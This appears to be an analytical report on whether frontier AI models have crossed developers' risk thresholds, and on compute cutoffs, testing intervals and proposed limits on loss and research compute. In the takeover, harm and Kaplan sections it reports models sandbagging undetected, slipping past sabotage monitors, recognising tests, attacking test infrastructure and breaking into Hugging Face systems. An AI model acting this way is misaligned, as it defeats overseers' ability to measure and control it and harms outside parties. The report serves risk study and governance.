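Experts disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that models got nearly everything right on most of the company's automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued that a model that couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job posed very little risk of automating research. Sixteen opinions are thin evidence for such an important decision, and opinion soon began to shift. In a similar survey, described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 people thought that model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its scaffold.

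The tests had quickly become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a benchmark in which models have to reproduce research results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, the other way to cross the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate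 but did not show how close the estimate was to two.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reads METR's main assessment and Anthropic's policy as implying that the threshold "has already been crossed".

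The measurements are too imprecise to show whether the threshold of a twofold speedup has been crossed. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of it, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace 1.7-fold, which is below the threshold.

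METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make the higher figure the better estimate. All these figures describe progress on well-specified tasks. METR adds that much of the evidence it had to redact was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very unsure how to combine it.

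A model can also cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, but that is further off. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the company's internal data that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

### The scale of each crossing

| Date | Model | Threshold or test | Training compute (FLOP) | Tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 | Standard of evidence |
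|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic: known biological and chemical weapons | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.9 | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI: High, biology | No estimate | Unknown | Not ruled out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | No estimate | Unknown | Not ruled out |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI's first full network attack | 3 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 to 1.8 | Ability shown, but no formal threshold |
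| July 2026 | Anthropic's models of mid-July | Anthropic: automated AI research | 3 × 10^26, if like Fable 5.0 | 1.2 | Disputed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | No estimate | Unknown | Shown, according to OpenAI |

The evidence for these compute figures is weak. Epoch AI grades its estimate for Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, or 0.4 to 1.0 steps beyond GPT-4. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series falls near the bottom of that range. The low figure for Mythos Preview is the one Nesov supposes for Fable 5.0, and the high figure comes from a calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*. Anthropic's later disclosure makes the lower end more likely.

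GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a model crossing a threshold, but nobody has published an estimate of its training compute. We can partly fill this gap by converting its loss to effective compute as before, which puts its pretraining between 0.4 and 1.5 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4's. This figure excludes reinforcement learning, which probably contributed a great deal to Astra's hacking.

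The Claude models look further beyond GPT-4 in effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as raw compute. If methods improved 2.8-fold a year from March 2023, Opus 4 was 1.8 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 and Mythos Preview was 2.5 to 3.2. If they improved tenfold a year, a rate that includes gains from post-training, Opus 4 was 3.0 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 and Mythos Preview was 4.2 to 4.9.

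The raw figures also go out of date quickly. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that pretraining methods introduced after Fable 5.0 save about two thirds of the compute. If so, a developer with those methods could match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP, only 0.7 steps beyond GPT-4.

### Takeover

No company has declared that a model has crossed a threshold for takeover. When OpenAI released Astra, it rated the model Critical only for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are still exploratory.

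The companies have become a little less confident, though. In 2025 Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be below the next autonomy threshold in its policy at the time, according to METR. In a report on the models it had deployed by that summer, Anthropic assessed the risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

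Some of the abilities that a takeover would require have also begun to appear. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it did so undetected. When told to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. These experiments measured what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules, even though its ability to evade oversight had grown. A company that relied on good behaviour alone would have to be sure that its behaviour tests were sound, which is harder when a model can deliberately underperform.

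### Harm so far

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, the month Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that the share who had experienced one had not detectably increased.

This is good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but such polls could miss a lot. Online crime was already very common. In another poll that June, by AP-NORC, 58 percent of US adults said they received suspected scams every day, and 17 percent said they had at some point been tricked into giving away money (*Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026). If 20 percent of adults report an incident in each of two polls of 1,000 people, the difference between the polls has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points,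 or about nine million people. Polls also can't measure the danger to a power grid before someone attacks one.

September was probably too early in any case. The leading companies' models refuse many harmful requests, so a criminal may prefer an open model, which has published parameters and safeguards that anyone can remove. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If the gap stays the same, an open model will match Fable 5 around the end of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027.

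Safeguards are part of the reason no known catastrophe has occurred, but they have been incomplete. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. No known catastrophe resulted from the gap, whether or not anyone used it to plan an attack. Very few people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen, and those who do still need materials, a laboratory and a lot of patience.

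Catastrophes are also so rare that a year without one is only weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk. If AI had raised the chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 percent to 10 percent a year, the chance of six months without one would still be about 95 percent.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer, while it improved its isolation and monitoring. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it monitors.

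Astra played no part in the break-in. OpenAI later built a test in which models faced the hardest ExploitGym tasks and could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The weaker model was therefore more dangerous in that situation, although a threshold based on ability alone would rank Astra as more dangerous.

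### How the forecasts did

The table compares the earlier forecasts with the record. "Effective" distances for what happened assume that methods improved between 2.8-fold and tenfold a year.

| Forecast | Milestone | Tenfold steps forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Knowledge for a large biological attack by mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 0.9 to 3.0 raw, 1.5 to 3.9 effective | A lesser ability not ruled out in May 2025, at 0.9 raw and 1.8 to 3.0 effective |
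| Steinhardt, 2023 | Superhuman hacking, programming and mathematics by 2030 | 2.7 raw | Partly reached, four years early |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The whole job of an AI researcher by the end of 2027 | 2 to 3 raw, 3 to 6 effective | Open; Anthropic's progress had about doubled in pace, with models at perhaps 1.2 raw and 2.6 to 4.5 effective |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman programming in early 2027 | 3.0 raw | Open; research was accelerating ahead of schedule |
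| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive work | 6.7, with 2020 methods | Probably not reached |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 9, with 2020 methods | Not reached |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023 | Text a judge cannot tell from a scientist's | 9.7, with 2023 methods | No known test |

Amodei predicted the timing and scale well. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out help with biological weapons in the first months of the period he had named, and the effective compute was within the range his growth rates implied. This is not an independent check, because Anthropic is his own company, although OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Amodei had also predicted that a model could supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale attack. That is more than giving a novice significant help, and no company has shown that a model can do it.

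AI has advanced faster in hacking and mathematics than Steinhardt forecast. "Superhuman" is still too strong a word for its hacking, because Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. In Hong's tests, the best models performed worse than an employee at ordinary work.

The near-term forecasters were roughly right about dates, or too cautious, but they expected too much raw compute. *AI 2027* is the clearest case. Its forecast of the pace was about right, but it relied partly on training runs growing faster than known runs have. Mowshowitz judges the acceleration of research to be ahead of the scenario's schedule.

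The events of 2025 and 2026 cannot refute the far estimates, because nobody has built transformative AI. Mythos Preview was between a quarter and a half of the way to Barnett and Besiroglu's middle estimate in effective compute, so their figure may still be right for transformative AI. But models became dangerous in narrower ways while still far from that milestone. One met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks while still failing to do the work of an ordinary employee.

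Even specialists underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up before it went to Anthropic and estimated a twofold one. But if Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI sped up research by less than 1.5 times, and Greenblatt's forecast was much closer.

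Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over 18 months, the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, and it was 94 percent by September. These forecasts concern revenue and benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence of how well anyone can predict a dangerous ability.

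Experts on biological risk made a similar mistake. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most did not expect this before 2030, but a test showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts only 0.3 orders of magnitude (about twofold) beyond GPT-4.

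The typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if a model reached that level. A model had already reached it by the time the institute published these estimates, so by the experts' own figures the risk had grown fivefold. They also thought that using both safeguards on models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could reverse most of the increase.

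## Compute cutoffs, testing intervals and proposed replacements

Several laws on advanced AI apply only above a set amount of training compute, because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. Each cutoff is in effect an estimate of how large a model must be before it might be dangerous enough to need attention. The table puts the main cutoffs on the same scale as the forecasts. Heim and Koessler describe the European law and the American order of 2023, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) covers the two state laws.

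| Rule | Cutoff (FLOP) | Tenfold steps from GPT-4 | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 0.3 below | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model against theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 0.7 above | The developer notifies the government and shares its security measures and test results |
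| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | 2.3 below | The same duties |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 0.7 above | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10^24 | 1.3 below | Nobody may train the model |

### The legal cutoffs

The European Commission explained that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose abilities nobody yet understood well. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

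The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low as an estimate of where catastrophe begins, since OpenAI's testers found GPT-4 of little use for building weapons. It worked better as a point at which to start looking for dangerous capabilities. Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out significant help with biological weapons, probably took 5 to 20 times as much compute. But the threshold also covered many models that raised no such concern. According to Rijo, Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above it by June 2025. Opus 4 was the only one of these to which Anthropic or OpenAI had by then applied its stricter safeguards.

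The American order set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when no known model had reached it, so it targeted the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the threshold. The order set a lower threshold for biological models because a specialised model can be useful for weapons work with far less compute. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, exceeded this lower threshold with about 10^24 FLOP, while AlphaFold, at about 10^20, was a thousand times below it.

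California and New York kept the 10^26 compute cutoff but added a revenue test, so the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, these companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it involves imminent danger. Opus 4 may have been below the compute cutoff, since Epoch AI's probable range for its training compute starts at half of 10^26.

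Whether a model crosses a compute cutoff can also depend on which operations count. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's text also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total and many companies might fine-tune the same model. That was sensible then but is less so now that some developers may use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for each stage would be below California's cutoff if only pretraining counted and above it if both stages did.

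### Treaty caps

People who want to ban large training runs have proposed lower compute cutoffs than legislators, who mostly want information. The open letter of March 2023 would have capped training at GPT-4's level for six months. In *Time* that month, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as training became more efficient.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, since a developer could otherwise keep improving an existing model by reinforcement learning.

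Scher and colleagues chose a low cap of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows where the danger begins and better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. If methods improved 2.8-fold a year, 10^24 FLOP in November 2025 matched about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of March 2023. The cap would therefore have allowed models nearly as good as GPT-4. Models trained under a fixed cap would soon pass that level as methods improved, so the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

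Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking chips. Under the draft, they would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit format, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to reach the cap. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit, equal to eight of the best chips of 2024.

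Such a cap would rule out every leading model since GPT-4. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where one expects the threshold to be. The cap would avoid a substantial risk in the view of someone who expects the danger about two tenfold steps away, but only a very small one for someone who thinks it is probably eight steps away.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP makes enforcement look harder. A developer could perform 10^26 FLOP in three months with about 32,000 H100s, and 10^25 with about 3,200. backslashN points to Plan A, a slowdown plan whose designers thought it safe to publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough for dangerous use, publishing the algorithms could help people whom inspectors aren't watching. A group with 3,200 chips would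 still lack Anthropic's methods and training exercises unless it stole or copied them.

### How often developers test

A developer has to decide how much a model can improve before it needs another round of safety tests. The first company policies set this interval as a multiple of effective compute. In September 2023, Anthropic chose a fourfold increase. OpenAI promised that December to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold interval. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning, to catch improvements that needed little compute.

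The number of tests per tenfold step is 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the multiple. The other columns are based on the same assumptions as before, that each tenfold step removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, that effective compute grows 16-fold a year (Redwood Research's estimate), and that time horizons double every 131 days (METR's estimate).

| Test after a rise of | Tests per tenfold step | Reducible loss removed between tests | Time between tests | Growth in time horizon between tests |
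|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 10% | 3 months | 1.6-fold |
| Fourfold | 1.7 | 19% | 6 months | 2.6-fold |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 24% | 8 months | 3.5-fold |

Under the sixfold rule, a model with a 12-hour time horizon could have a successor with a 42-hour horizon before the next test was due. That is safe only if dangerous abilities develop gradually or the tests give warning well in advance. Anthropic tried to ensure early warning with a buffer of about a sixfold increase in effective compute between the warning and the danger, which was more than the fourfold interval between tests.

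A case from 2026 suggests that these intervals were too long for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to master the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded. Judging by the loss of OpenAI's models, effective compute had risen between 1.6-fold and fourfold. Pretraining alone would not have triggered a new test under Google DeepMind's old rule, and might not have under Anthropic's.

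The companies have since dropped fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and internal agents substantially more capable than earlier ones. Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. A fixed schedule is simpler to apply than a trigger based on effective compute, which is hard to estimate when much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust when progress speeds up. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow 2.6-fold in six months, the longest gap between reports. If that pace doubled, they would grow almost sevenfold in the same period.

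### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler support compute cutoffs but accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, then test those models to determine which safeguards they need. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the total without learning how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to evade the rule usually gets a worse model. Large runs are expensive, so the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

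Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against the cutoffs in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. Small models kept overtaking much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon-180B, which had been released less than a year earlier and had 22 times as many parameters.

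That example is less striking when measured in compute, because Meta trained its small model on so much text that the training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth as much as Falcon. Still, a fivefold reduction in under a year is enough to undermine a fixed cutoff fairly quickly. Hooker recommended cutoffs that move with the models released each year and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

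Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of the cutoffs and had described the existing rules inaccurately. They agreed that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. They also saw reasons to raise a cutoff over time, since large models might turn out to be harmless and a fixed cutoff would cover more small developers as computing gets cheaper.

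By 2026, Hooker's prediction had largely come true for the 10^26 FLOP threshold, since some Claude models trained with less compute had advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if nothing limited the speed of its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data require so much of it.

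California's law treats a company as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations. If Fable is above that threshold, as outside estimates suggest, Anthropic is covered. But the duty to publish a safety report with each new frontier model would not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold, however capable they are.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a lower cutoff of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The revenue test already addresses much of the concern about small developers, so lowering the cutoff would add little to their burden. It would also cover far more of the strong models, but the rule would still be less strict than it was in 2023. If methods have improved 2.8-fold a year, 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of October 2023, so the new cutoff would correspond to a higher level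 of ability than the American order's did.

The lower cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would also go out of date. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as Nesov supposes, a model of equal ability will take less than 10^25 by late 2029 if methods improve 2.8-fold a year, or by the end of 2027 if they improve tenfold a year. The lower cutoff is a reasonable first filter for the next year or two, provided somebody has the authority to keep lowering it.

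### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki would measure what a company gets out of its compute instead of how much it uses. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to go below that loss until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would move to the next limit after reaching a milestone, which might be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared standards for testing such models by the time developers first use them.

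A loss limit would cover a model trained so efficiently that its compute stays below a FLOP cutoff. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute because greater efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a common limit per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the danger than they are. If one company's tokenizer produces 30 percent more tokens from the same text than another's, a loss of 0.70 per token at the second company is equivalent to 0.54 at the first. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct and that Pachocki had not yet proposed a specific rule. Measuring loss per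 character on a shared set of texts would remove most of the problem.

Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which is a harder problem to fix. If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.88 in 2024, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They think this researcher could then probably build still smarter systems without breaking the limit.

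A company could also raise its model's loss without making the model much less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this at once, but might have trouble with subtler changes. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of training and adding a second training objective. A company might have honest reasons for either, and neither would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it.

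Kaplan also objects that a limit could make models less safe by pushing companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. If a reinforcement learning exercise awards points wrongly, it can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. He cites an automated test for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through post-training at about the same time. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better.

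Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It is weak because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. He concedes OpenAI's point that better pretraining makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. He expects monitoring models to improve as well, but nobody has shown that they will keep up with the models they monitor.

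### Kaplan's set of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures, which Faisal lists. The first is a general score taken after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The second tests whether a model can evade safety monitors, and the third measures how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The ECI would have caught o3. It is also harder to manipulate, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. But it measures general ability, so a model could become much better at hacking with little change in its score. Also, nobody can score a model until the company has finished it, and by then somebody could steal it.

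A shared ECI limit would require every company to test its models in the same way. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's unreleased November model scores 186.3 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a limit of 180 would stop Anthropic but not OpenAI. However, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

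Tests of evasion directly measure an ability that a takeover would need, but they could miss it in a model that hides it. Astra underperformed without being detected when OpenAI told it to. Measuring the speed of research would give warning of runaway self-improvement regardless of a company's compute or loss. However, METR's estimate for Anthropic, about 1.3 to 3 times, is too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed a limit of two times.

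Outsiders can't check any of these figures from public information, so the plan depends on independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving evaluators this access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first set of internal figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

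### Unused algorithmic progress

A limit on finished models, however it is measured, leaves researchers free to keep finding better methods. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang. A thief or a rival could use it, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

Based on OpenAI's figures, if the company stopped at a compute limit for a year while its methods kept improving at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026, a single training run could then reduce its models' loss by as much as it fell between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because some methods need testing at full scale and loss can't fall below a minimum.

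Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support Pachocki's proposal. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time does good, and companies might lift the limit slowly or never. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical in a comment under Davidmanheim's post. He doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit that ends when developers reach a safety milestone.

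A different approach is to limit the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move most of it away from making models more capable. In their example, the share of compute used for that purpose falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the rest goes mainly to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

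Unlike limits on loss and training compute, this would slow the discovery of better methods. It would not stop a company from using existing methods to train a dangerous model within its allowance. A company could also move the chips back overnight if the agreement collapsed, and auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In the same example, the company trains on some of the work it does for customers.

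In December 2026 a California senator introduced SB 27, a bill that combines several of these ideas. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. From April 2027 these companies could use only a set percentage of their compute for such research. They would also have to wait for a fixed period before using a new model to help with that research, much as Amodei has proposed. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. The spending test would cover a rich company that trains very efficiently, as long as it has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP, but a group that copied the company's methods and spent less than $1 billion would be exempt.
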